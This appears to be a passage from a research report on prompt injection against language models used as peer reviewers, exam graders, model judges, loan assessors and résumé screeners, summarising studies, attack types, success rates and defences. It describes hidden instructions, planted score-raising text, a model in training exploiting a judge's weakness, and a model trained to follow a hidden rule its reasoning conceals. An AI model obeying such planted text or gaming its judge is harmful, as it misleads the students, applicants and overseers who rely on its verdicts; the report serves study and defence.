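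ICML 2026, a conference with more than 24,000 papers and about 17,000 reviewers, randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned language models or one that allowed limited help. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found that the assignment had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted at least one use that it prohibited. Because so many reviewers broke the rules, AI use differed less between the two groups than the rules intended, so the experiment provides little evidence about how AI itself affects decisions. It also did not test hidden instructions from authors.

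### ICML's hidden phrases

ICML's organisers adopted the authors' technique of hiding instructions in papers, using it to catch reviewers who had broken a ban on language models. They describe the method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). The ban, Policy A, covered any use of language models in reviewing, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Every reviewer under Policy A had either chosen it or said that both policies were acceptable.

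The conference organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. For each submission, they drew two at random and added text to the PDF, invisible to human readers, with an instruction for language models to include both in the review. If a reviewer uploaded the file to a model and copied its answer, the phrases would appear in the conference's system.

Drawing the phrases at random protects honest reviewers. Tools that detect AI writing by its style can repeatedly flag an honest reviewer who writes like a model, and they are poor at distinguishing a generated review from one that AI only polished. Rao and colleagues, whose work ICML adapted, therefore wanted a test whose error rate did not depend on how people write. A random draw achieves this because a reviewer's writing habits cannot influence which phrases are chosen.

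Even a low error rate per review can lead to false accusations when there are tens of thousands of reviews. In one scheme, Rao and colleagues instructed the model to begin its review with a particular phrase drawn from 1,200 possibilities. An honest review would match its assigned phrase by chance at most once in 1,200 cases, but 30,000 honest reviews could still produce 25 false accusations. The researchers therefore controlled the family-wise error rate, the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole collection.

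A dictionary of 170,000 phrases gives about 14.4 billion possible pairs, so the chance that the organisers draw a given pair is below one in ten billion. The risk for an honest review is higher, because it may contain several phrases from the dictionary. If it contains ten, they form 45 pairs, and the chance that one of them is the assigned pair is about 1 in 320 million. For 30,000 such reviews, the chance of at least one false match is roughly 0.0001. ICML calculated the same figure for its actual family-wise error rate.

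The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. A person inspected each one to make sure the reviewer hadn't just quoted the hidden text to complain about it. ICML deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because the check had flagged more than half of their reviews. Many authors at the conference have to review in return for submitting, and 398 of the 506 reviewers were in this group. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions, regardless of the quality of the papers or the reviews.

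The organisers concede that the check was easy to evade and that word of it spread during almost the whole review period. A reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the answer. The model could also fail to comply, although in tests before the submission deadline most leading models included the phrases more than 80% of the time. The survey suggests that the check missed many violations, since 22.5% of Policy A respondents admitted using a model, while the 506 reviewers were about 3% of everyone who reviewed. That 3% understates their share of Policy A reviewers, because only some of the other reviewers were under that policy. The survey also counted people who never uploaded the paper, whom the hidden phrases could not have caught.

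ICML's figures provide evidence from real reviewers, which the simulations lack. In 795 cases a reviewer gave a model the submitted file, the model followed text concealed in it, and the reviewer handed in the result without removing two odd phrases. An instruction hidden by a paper's author would have reached those models the same way. It might have worked less often, because praising a bad paper conflicts with what the reviewer asked for, whereas including a phrase does not. Lin overlooks this difference when citing a 98.6% success rate from Rao and colleagues as proof that hidden instructions work. That figure is the share of reviews in which models from 2024 and earlier included a made-up citation.

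ICML's phrases also meet Lin's standard for an honest trap, because they revealed the use of AI without improving a paper's chances of acceptance.

### Objections to the NeurIPS version

NeurIPS also used hidden text for its 2026 conference, and reviewers soon noticed. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports their complaints. The conference bars reviewers from uploading submissions to chatbots because that breaches confidentiality, but they may use chatbots for background research.

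Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts the PDFs he reviews into Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. He found an instruction in the first of the eight papers he was reviewing, assumed that the authors had planted it, and rejected the paper. The organisers had inserted it as a trap, and Auer withdrew the accusation after he found hidden text in a second paper and read a discussion of it on Reddit. He thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason without learning of their mistake. If so, authors who had followed every rule had their papers rejected because of the trap.

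Auer also objects on principle, arguing that setting a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the effort at ICML and shared its method with NeurIPS, answers that researchers there gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of AI-generated reviews that reviewers had put no effort into. Shah's case is stronger for ICML than for NeurIPS, because ICML punished only people who had accepted the ban when they could have asked for the looser policy.

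Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. She calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that may remove some bad reviews without solving the larger problems of peer review. If the phrases were also the same in every paper, NeurIPS gave up much of the protection that random selection provides. The examples quoted in The Transmitter are ordinary reviewing language that an honest reviewer could easily write. The organising committee declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the check less effective.

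The committee has been telling reviewers who report the hidden text not to penalise the paper. A reviewer who finds the text and rejects the paper without reporting it will not get that message.

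## Inflated marks from automated graders and model judges

A language model may be the only grader of an exam answer or a chatbot's reply, so text that manipulates the model into raising the mark changes the result directly. By contrast, a paper under peer review usually has other reviewers whose reports can outweigh a manipulated one.

### How a model gives a mark

A grading application sends the model a rubric followed by the submission. The rubric lists the criteria and describes what earns each number of points. The model usually writes a few sentences of reasons and then a score. If the rubric has several criteria, software adds up the points. Developers use the same method to compare chatbots, because human raters are slow and expensive. A model that scores or compares texts is called a model judge.

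Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, describe a judgment, in slightly simplified notation, as

*R* = *P*(*X*ₙ, *C*)

where *X*ₙ is the set of *n* texts to judge, *C* is the context (the instructions, criteria and any examples), *P* is the model and *R* is its verdict. When *n* is 1, the judge gives an absolute score, also known as a pointwise score. When *n* is 2, it makes a pairwise comparison and picks the better text. The submitter normally controls only part of *X*ₙ.

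A submitter can raise a mark in three ways without doing better work. They can plant an instruction to the grader, such as a demand for full marks. They can add a universal phrase, a few words that mean nothing in context but raise the scores of many submissions. Or they can change surface features by making the text longer, more confident or more flattering.

A planted instruction is prompt injection, and Al Masoud and colleagues count universal phrases as well. Under a narrower definition that requires an instruction, these phrases don't qualify, and a filter that looks for commands would miss them. Surface features such as confidence and length are not injection under either definition, and a student whose writing has them has broken no rule.

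### School-leaving essays in Estonia

Estonia plans to introduce computer-based final exams in 2027. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could help mark them, using 781 ninth-grade and 764 twelfth-grade essays from a 2024 trial exam. Two people had marked each essay. The rubric has nine criteria worth up to 3 points each, for a total of 27, and the researchers sent each essay to the model nine times, once per criterion. On the ninth-grade essays, GPT-4.1's average mark was 1.71 points higher than the human average of 16.08.

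For the injection test, the researchers drew 100 ninth-grade essays at random and added one sentence to the end of each, with a supposed override of the grading instructions and a demand for the maximum score. GPT-4.1 (the April 2025 version) then gave the essays 6.43 points more on average, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points.

The average understates the effect because good essays' scores had little room to rise. If the sample was typical, GPT-4.1 would have given these essays about 18 points without the added sentence, leaving room for about 9 more. The sentence raised scores by roughly 70% of that. Karjus and colleagues don't present the test as a systematic analysis, and it covered only one model and one sentence. But ordinary variation between two runs could hardly have raised all 100 scores by at least 2 points.

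The grading prompt put the essay inside triple quotation marks but did not tell the model to treat commands inside them as part of the essay. Karjus and colleagues suggest adding such a rule but did not test one. They also expect a human marker to catch injections, which is reasonable when the injected text is visible and somebody reads the essay. Comparing marks would be a weaker check. Estonia's upper-secondary exam already averages two markers' scores and calls in a third marker if they differ by more than 30%. If that means 30% of the scale, a model's mark inflated by 6.43 points could stay within the limit, because 6.43 points is only 24% of the scale.

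### Protected prompts on newer graders

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested protected prompts on more recent models. They used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. Their attacker is a student who submits once and does not know the question, rubric or model in advance, so the same planted text has to work across all of them.

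The researchers tried three kinds of text: a handwritten command, a command that a second model had refined based on how practice scores changed, and a set of 32 invented grading examples in which answers of any quality received full marks. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the score at all, and 56.9% did on average. That threshold is low, so some of the successes may be ordinary variation in scores.

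Handwritten commands raised every score from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They succeeded in 84–91% of cases on Gemini 3 Flash, depending on the subject, and in 64–99% on GPT-5-mini. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 they succeeded in less than 10% of cases, and in some subjects the average mark fell slightly. The invented examples were more effective on Claude, succeeding in 20–72% of cases. They contain no command for the model to disregard, and they look like the sample gradings that many operators include to show a model how strict to be.

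The researchers then tried two defences: a warning in the grading prompt, and PIGuard, a separate model that reads each answer first and flags injections. The table shows how often the attacks still raised the score.

| Grader | Command, with warning | Command, with PIGuard | Invented examples, with warning | Invented examples, with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
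| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

The warning is free and changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%, but it left most graders easy to manipulate. The figures for PIGuard make it look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers assumed that every flagged answer would get the mark it earned without the planted text. In practice, somebody would have to remove the text or mark the answer by hand. PIGuard also missed 22% of the invented examples. Another guard model, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the handwritten commands but only 3% of the invented examples.

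These results suggest that the rule Karjus and colleagues proposed would have reduced the Estonian gains without eliminating them, but nobody has tested the rule on GPT-4.1.

### Why plain commands often win

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) compared four ways of planting an instruction. The simplest was a bare command to give a top score. The second put a string of long, rare words before the command, an idea from the winning entry in a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to make model judges disagree. The third put the command after relevant-looking text and an abrupt change of format. The fourth used an automated search that repeatedly altered the text and kept the changes that worked.

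Each model judged 50 items from each of four tasks. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least 2 points or reversed a comparison.

| Judge | Bare command | Rare words and command | Misleading context | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
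| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

The rare words made the command less effective on all five models. Each figure comes from 200 cases, so chance alone could move it by six or seven points. The small gap on GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the consistent direction across all five models is more convincing. On Llama 3.2 3B, the bare command even did slightly better than the automated search.

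The table probably overstates what a submitter can achieve. Maloyan and Namiot also tested attacks that altered the operator's prompt, which a student or contestant normally can't do, and the table's averages fall between the results for the two kinds of access. With access only to the submission, the bare command succeeded in 42.3% of cases and the automated search in 53.2%.

A bare command works because a grader has to be good at following written instructions, a skill all the models share. Rare words give the model no instruction to follow and may make the submission look worse. Li, Filippov and colleagues found that commands refined by automated search did worse than handwritten ones. A score shows that an attempt failed but not why, so it gives the search little information for improving the next one.

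*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger comparison of 15 attacks. The best attack on each of the four judges in its main test was a fixed combination of several ready-made tricks. Attacks that were tuned on one model's internals or that searched its vocabulary worked poorly on other models. All the searches were limited, so an attacker with more computing power might do better.

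Elaborate attacks beat simple ones when the attacker can practise on a suitable model. The automated search was the most successful attack on four of the five judges that Maloyan and Namiot tested. Al Masoud and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver, a 2024 method that tuned planted text on open models and made them choose the attacker's answer in 89–99% of cases. The best handwritten text succeeded in about 40%. Text tuned on Llama 3 8B also worked on GPT-4 in 79% of cases.

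### Universal phrases and constant answers since 2024

In 2024, submitters could fool some model judges without giving them any command. Al Masoud and colleagues summarise experiments by Raina and others, who used a small open model to find phrases, some only four words long, that could inflate scores. Adding these phrases to almost any text made Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 give it top scores. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a fake chatbot that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular automated ranking, after correction for answer length.

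The phrase attack failed in a later test by Li, Xu and colleagues, who included phrase search among their 15 attacks. The text it produced lowered scores on average for all four judges, after an adjustment for changes in the answer's quality.

The evidence on newer judges concerns other attacks. Across seven attacks, the success rate against GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 82.8%, but the average adjusted increase in score was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The success rate looks worse than it is because Li, Xu and colleagues subtract any change in a separate measure of the answer's quality from the change in score. If planted text makes an answer worse by that measure and the judge's score stays the same, the attack counts as a success. The small average increase is therefore a better guide to how much the attacks affected GPT-5's scoring. The increase was about twice as large for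 GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company.

Meaningless padding still affected at least one commercial service. Li, Xu and colleagues submitted a flawed answer to PAI-Judge, a grading service from Alibaba Cloud. Ordinary planted commands barely changed its scores. After the researchers reworked the answer and added irrelevant text of various lengths, the average of its subscores ranged from about 3 to 8 out of 10. They tested only one answer, and its scores fell as well as rose, so a submitter could not have relied on the trick without testing it first.

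### The same judge with a different prompt

Al Masoud and colleagues report that the choice of prompt template can change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. They took the figure from an earlier version of the study by Li, Xu and colleagues. The revised version shows larger differences for single attacks.

The researchers tested the same judges with three widely used templates, asking them to choose between a poor translation and a good one. The attack text imitated the end of the grading task and the start of a new one. No template was safest for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The attack made Mistral fail in 37.5% of cases with the plainest template and in 96.25% with one called Arena-Hard. Llama never failed with Arena-Hard but failed in 73.3% of cases with a template from Google.

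A template determines what the model does between reading the submission and giving the verdict. It can include instructions to write its own answer first, compare named qualities or explain its choice. Each step adds text that the model then takes into account, and models differ in how they respond to it. The template also determines how the start and end of the submission are marked, which probably matters for an attack that fakes the ending.

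The position of a warning may matter too. Li, Filippov and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B's attention, the weight it placed on each sentence of its input, while it generated a mark. A rule before the student's answer, stating that everything in the answer was data, cut attention to the planted command by 54.5%, while warnings after the answer cut it by 28–32%. Attention is an indirect sign of influence, so these results support the idea that position matters but don't prove it.

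Li, Xu and colleagues built a safer template by swapping one component at a time and keeping the changes that reduced attack success. They did this with one judge (OpenChat 3.5), one attack and one language pair. The resulting template still cut Mistral 7B's failure rate from 96.25% to 14.2%. They did not test it against an attacker who knew the new template.

Their other defences either disrupted the scoring of honest answers or gave no protection. Breaking words into unusual fragments before the judge read them cut attack success from about 60% to 17%, but preserved only 30% of the judge's normal scoring of honest answers. Using a second model to look for attacks cut success to 27%, but that model accepted only two-thirds of honest answers. Delimiters around the submission, a reminder after it and a written warning each preserved more than 92% of normal scoring but did nothing to stop the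 attacks. The warnings that Li, Filippov and colleagues tried worked better, perhaps because they were worded differently or tested on newer models.

### Absolute scores and pairwise comparison

In the main test by Li, Xu and colleagues, the strongest attack succeeded in 94.55% of cases with absolute scoring and 51.06% with pairwise comparison. Part of the gap arises because almost any increase in score counted as success with absolute scoring, whereas in a comparison the poor answer had to beat a good reference answer. For example, planted text could raise an answer's score from 3 to 5 out of 10, but the answer would still lose to one that deserves 9. The attack usually did even worse when there were more candidates to beat, although the researchers tested this only with OpenChat 3.5.

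Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that surface features sway pairwise comparisons more than absolute scores. They recorded which of two chatbot answers each of four Llama and Qwen judges preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of preferences based on absolute scores. The rates were almost the same for all three kinds of rewriting.

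In a second test, the two answers followed the formatting instructions equally well. When judges scored the answers separately, they gave equal marks in 85–93% of cases. When they compared the answers side by side, they declared a tie in only 2–7%, although the prompt allowed ties and asked them to consider only the formatting. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar problem without any manipulation. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. Both judges still picked winners, and the winner often changed when they repeated the comparison.

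Pairwise comparison counts even a tiny difference between two answers as a complete win. A planted command that gives only a modest boost won't beat a clearly better answer, but a confident tone can decide between two answers that are about equally good. Maloyan and Namiot recommend pairwise comparison wherever possible, but that advice suits a contest with strong entries better than a ranking of similar chatbots. An exam grader could compare each answer with a good reference answer, which would make inflation harder but give less information about partial credit.

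### Single judges and panels

Maloyan and Namiot also tested committees of different models, which decided comparisons by majority vote and took the median of scores. The automated search succeeded in 26.8% of decisions by committees of five and 19.3% by committees of seven. The bare command succeeded in 18.7% and 12.4%, respectively. By comparison, three filters together missed 42.1% of the texts from the automated search and 18.5% of bare commands.

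The doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, October 2026) presents the seven-member committee's result as a fall from 73.8% to 19.3%. It repeats the 2025 figures, so it does not independently confirm them. The 73.8% is the rate for Gemma 3 4B, the weakest judge. Claude 3 Opus, the best single judge, gave way in 42.9% of cases, so the committee's advantage over it was about 24 points.

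Voting helps only if most judges usually resist the attack. Suppose an attack fools each of seven judges 30% of the time, independently. It then fools a majority only 13% of the time. If it instead fools each judge 60% of the time, it fools a majority 71% of the time, and the panel is worse than a single judge.

Real judges are not independent, and shared weaknesses reduce the benefit further. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is

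*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here *φ* was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent judges would have produced less than one such case. The panel got 72.0% right and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

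*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no clear gain from juries over the most accurate single judge on any of seven test sets. In 82 of 83 confident mistakes by a separate decision model, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

Neither study involved attacks, and a panel can be more robust than its members without being more accurate. To fool a panel, planted text has to work on several models at once. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks built on open models transferred to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in only 22–35% of attempts. Between open models, 50–63% transferred, so a panel of small open models offers much less protection. Adding two weak judges to a resistant one could even make the grading easier to manipulate, because the weak judges can outvote it.

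### When marks feed rankings or training

Manipulating a judge that ranks chatbots affects more people than inflating one student's exam mark, because people use the ranking to choose products. A high rank is also good publicity for the developer. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* used the same answer for every prompt, and warns that a developer could disguise the trick better. Using surface features to sway a judge is even harder to police, since a developer can train a chatbot to sound confident without planting any text to trick the judge.

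In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and software adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. If the judge has a weakness, the model can learn to exploit it even without an attacker. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o passed answers consisting only of punctuation in up to 35% of cases. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, a model in training discovered this kind of shortcut by itself and ended up writing only the opening words of a solution.

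In the study that found the weakness, new judges trained on examples of empty answers marked as wrong accepted almost none of the tested shortcuts. A list of banned phrases would be less useful, because an automated search through 1.5 million sentences found new shortcuts.

An attacker can also corrupt the judge itself. Al Masoud and colleagues describe experiments in which tampering with 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score of the attacker's model. In other experiments, small edits to a rubric left the judge's results on standard tests almost unchanged but lowered its accuracy on the targeted questions by up to 27.9%. Models trained on the judge's preferences picked up the same bias. Independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics higher than the originals, so even a careful operator might well have approved them.

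## Manipulated decisions on loan and job applications

Assessing a loan application or a résumé is also a kind of grading, but the grade decides whether somebody gets a loan or an interview. Applicants can influence the grade, and so can other people, who can get good applications rejected by adding text to an applicant's file or editing the documents that a lender or employer uses with every file.

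### Where text enters a loan decision

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or deny personal loans. Each application goes through five steps.

1. The applicant fills in a form. Software can check that an income is a number, but the employer's name or the purpose of the loan can be almost any text.
2. The applicant uploads bank statements and payslips. As with a CV, they control everything in the files, including the file names and any hidden text.
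3. Software fetches a credit report and an identity check from other companies. The applicant can't edit these records directly.
4. The application adds the lender's instructions and lending policy, perhaps with some example decisions. Employees can edit these, and so can anyone who gets into an employee's account.
5. The model returns an approval or a denial with reasons, and software acts on it.

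The records fetched in the third step can still contain an outsider's text. Lending Agent's *Prompt injection*, the documentation for a demonstration loan assistant, gives the example of an address-lookup service. Somebody could register an address containing an instruction, which the service would pass on to the model.

An applicant's bank statement also contains text written by other people, because whoever sends a payment chooses the description that appears beside it. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a controlled test in which they sent an online bank's customer €0.02 with instructions in the description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it displayed a fake request to log in again. The bank's filters missed the planted text because it looked too much like ordinary payment details, according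 to Blue41's *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant*. The bank has since fixed the weakness.

That test did not involve a loan, but if the customer later sent the statement to a lender, the stranger's text would go with it. Anyone who knows a person's account number may therefore be able to add text to that person's loan file, although nobody seems to have tested whether this could change a lending decision.

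### A weak applicant who wants approval

In *Prompt Injection Exploits Invisible PDF Text to Pass Credit Score Analysis*, a demonstration published in 2025, the security company Snyk built an application for a fictional bank. The application extracts the text of a customer's financial statement and asks GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to rate the customer's credit in one word. The model answered "poor" for the original PDF and "excellent" for a copy that looked identical but contained white text on the white page. The hidden text combined false claims about the customer's savings and payment record with an instruction to give the top rating.

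Snyk, a vendor, wrote both the application and the attack in this example, used an old model, and showed one result for each file instead of a success rate. The application also used the model's one-word answer as the credit assessment, without checking it against any other record.

In *PIBench*, a larger vendor test, Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber (2026) tried 53 attacks on 16 models for Taktile, which makes software for lenders. They planted text in form fields, documents, file names, messages to the model and the output of other software. The applicant was always high-risk, and a model passed if it reported the high risk, did not recommend approval and did not leak sensitive personal data.

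Without extra protection, five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, passed every test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, failed 27.3% of the time, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 10.9% of the time. The researchers then put tags around everything the lender had not written and told the models to treat tagged text as data. This cut the failure rate to 8.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

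In one attack, a bank statement contained a hidden note, supposedly from the lender's staff. The note claimed that the applicant's credit score of 520 was an error and should be 740. The form data still contained the real score. Without tags, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the correction and recommended approval. With tags, it reported the note, used the score of 520 and recommended denial.

Other attacks contained no command. A forged report from an invented risk-analysis firm, for example, gave an innocent explanation for each of the applicant's problems. Tags help less here, because labeling a document as data does not show whether its contents are true. With tags in place, the more sophisticated attacks still succeeded in 4.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for blunt ones. A forged report might also fool a human underwriter, so some of these failures are ordinary document fraud.

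These results may make approval look harder to obtain than it is. The applicant in the bank statement case had two bankruptcies, debt payments equal to 85% of income and no collateral, so there were plenty of reasons to reject the application. An applicant just below the lender's threshold would need much less help from planted text. Roelofs and colleagues also had a commercial interest in the result, because Taktile supplies the tagging.

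As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of planted text changing a real loan decision. Such cases could easily go unnoticed, because a loan obtained this way would look like any other bad loan when the borrower stopped paying.

### An outsider or insider who wants rejections

Somebody who wants valid applications rejected would do best to target the material from the fourth step, which the model reads with every file. Suppose a lender's policy asks self-employed applicants for two years of accounts, and a resentful employee changes this to five. The model now rejects people with three or four years of accounts and correctly cites the policy as its reason. A fall in the approval rate might reveal the change, but no single rejection would look wrong.

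Neither tags nor warnings about planted instructions would help, because the model is supposed to follow the policy. They also wouldn't help against an altered prompt template or example decisions in which good applicants are rejected. An outsider could also carry out such an attack by breaking into an employee's account or editing a public page that the lender's software consults. The AI risk catalogue from FINOS, a financial-industry group, lists malicious insiders and biased loan processing but gives no example of either attack on a lender.

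No published experiment seems to have altered a lending policy to see how many valid applications a model would then reject, but a study of racial bias gives some idea of how much a short trusted instruction can change a model's recommendations. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested models on real mortgage applications with the applicant's race and credit score changed. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval for Black applicants an average of 8.5 percentage points less often than for otherwise identical white ones. With an added instruction to use no bias, the approval gap disappeared and the gap in recommended interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

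Bowen and colleagues were auditing the models for discrimination, not attacking them. The instruction came from the operator and made the decisions fairer, but it shows that one short phrase in the operator's part of the input can change who gets a loan. A later version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), covered several generations of models and found that simple changes to the prompt also reduced the gaps. A malicious instruction to reject applicants might be more or less effective, though in peer review, hidden lines turned most acceptances into rejections.

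An insider with access to the model's training could hide the rule completely. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) trained a model that was supposed to judge whether applicants to an invented bank could repay a loan, but followed a hidden rule about which company now owned the debt the applicant wanted to pay off. In one example, the model approved an applicant whose old loan had passed through several companies to the bank itself. It declined the same applicant when a single line was changed to name a different loan to pay off. The model's written reasoning for the approval mentioned only income, steady employment, credit score and debts, so a reviewer would have found the approval sensible and seen no sign of the rule.

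### Four attacks on résumé screening

Researchers have tested résumé screening much more thoroughly than lending, and the decision has the same form. In December 2025, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested four ways of planting text in a résumé:

- an instruction to treat the candidate as a strong match
- a hidden list of keywords from the job advertisement
- a hidden entry for an invented job with the right experience
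- hidden notices claiming that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements

The test cases came from 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements. Models rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if it raised the rating by at least one level. The table shows the success rates for six of the twelve model settings, first without a defence and then with an instruction in the prompt to rate anyone who tries to cheat as no match.

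| Model | Instruction | Hidden keywords | Hidden experience | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% → 8.4% | 82.4% → 16.5% | 99.6% → 85.9% | 99.5% → 74.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% → 22.5% | 93.7% → 27.5% | 97.1% → 22.5% | 95.9% → 56.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% → 11.7% | 9.1% → 7.6% | 16.6% → 1.5% | 38.1% → 32.9% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6% → 1.1% | 6.6% → 0.3% | 40.0% → 1.3% | 97.5% → 44.2% |
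| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% → 4.2% | 8.3% → 6.7% | 19.2% → 6.1% | 50.8% → 20.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% → 24.9% | 13.5% → 7.7% | 28.9% → 13.7% | 33.0% → 25.8% |

The false notices about the job worked best in nine of the twelve settings. They change the standard that the model applies, not the candidate's qualifications, much as an altered lending policy would. The comparison between attacks is not quite fair, though, because the notices were long and repetitive, and some also included an instruction to the model to class every applicant as a strong match.

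Mu and colleagues suggest that the success rates were very high for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning because these models' safety training concentrates on whether an answer is harmful, and a favourable verdict on a candidate is not. But GPT-5 Mini had the same training when it used more reasoning, and the attacks then succeeded far less often. A keyword list also worked about as well as a direct order, which is odd. Unusually strict or unstable verdicts on the clean résumés could also produce this pattern, because almost any second verdict would then be higher. Repeating the clean test would help to separate these explanations.

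The researchers put the text at the beginning or end of the candidate's "About" section, in fields such as the name or location, or at the end of the résumé. They name the fields as the most dangerous position in one passage and the end of the résumé in another. In their results, the fields were the most vulnerable position in six of the twelve settings and the end of the résumé in four. An employer therefore can't protect itself by checking only one part of the document.

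Some of the verdicts that planted text raised may have been defensible, because people often disagree about candidates too. Three people with hiring experience judged 61 pairings of a candidate and a job, and in 36 of them they disagreed on whether the candidate matched the job at all. But all three rejected the same 19 candidates outright. The models rejected 94.7% of these candidates when their résumés were clean, but only 57.6% when the résumés contained planted text. This group of candidates is small, but it provides the best evidence in the study that planted text gets unsuitable candidates past screening.

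### Honest candidates whom the defences reject

Mu and colleagues also trained a model to notice and report instructions that don't belong in a document. They used 10,000 ordinary tasks, unrelated to hiring, with a stray instruction inserted into the material. They compared this training with the rule about cheating, apparently on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The last column of the table gives the share of candidates the model accepted when nobody had planted any text.

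| Defence | All four attacks, average success | Relaxed requirements, success | Clean résumés accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Rule in the prompt | 32.1% | 80.7% | 33.7% |
| Extra training | 26.8% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 41.1% | 26.8% |

The two defences together prevented more than half of the successful attacks, but they also cut acceptances of honest candidates by about two-fifths. The researchers report that the defences preserved 80.6% of the system's usefulness, but that figure is inflated because it also counts candidates the model would have rejected anyway. Some of the new rejections may have been correct, since the unprotected model accepted many people and the human judges were often stricter, but defences against cheating should not affect decisions about honest candidates.

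With the rule alone, an employer would lose 12.5 acceptances for every 100 honest applicants and gain almost no protection against false notices about the job. The rule would not be worth using alone if only one applicant in a hundred hides anything.

Roelofs and colleagues found no such drawback in lending. None of their 400 runs on harmless applications produced a false alarm, even though the applications contained suspicious-looking phrases, such as a company with "Override" in its name. But they counted a false alarm only when the model refused the task or reported an attack that wasn't there, so a model that became harsher and denied a good loan would not have been counted. Their claim that tags have no drawback holds for false alarms, but they did not show this for wrongful denials.

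A rule that rejects anyone who seems to be cheating can be used against honest applicants. A stranger who can put text in somebody's loan file through a payment description could get the loan denied by planting a clumsy attempt to have it approved. Removing the suspicious text and assessing the rest of the file would be fairer, as would asking the applicant about it.

### One applicant's gain in a ranking

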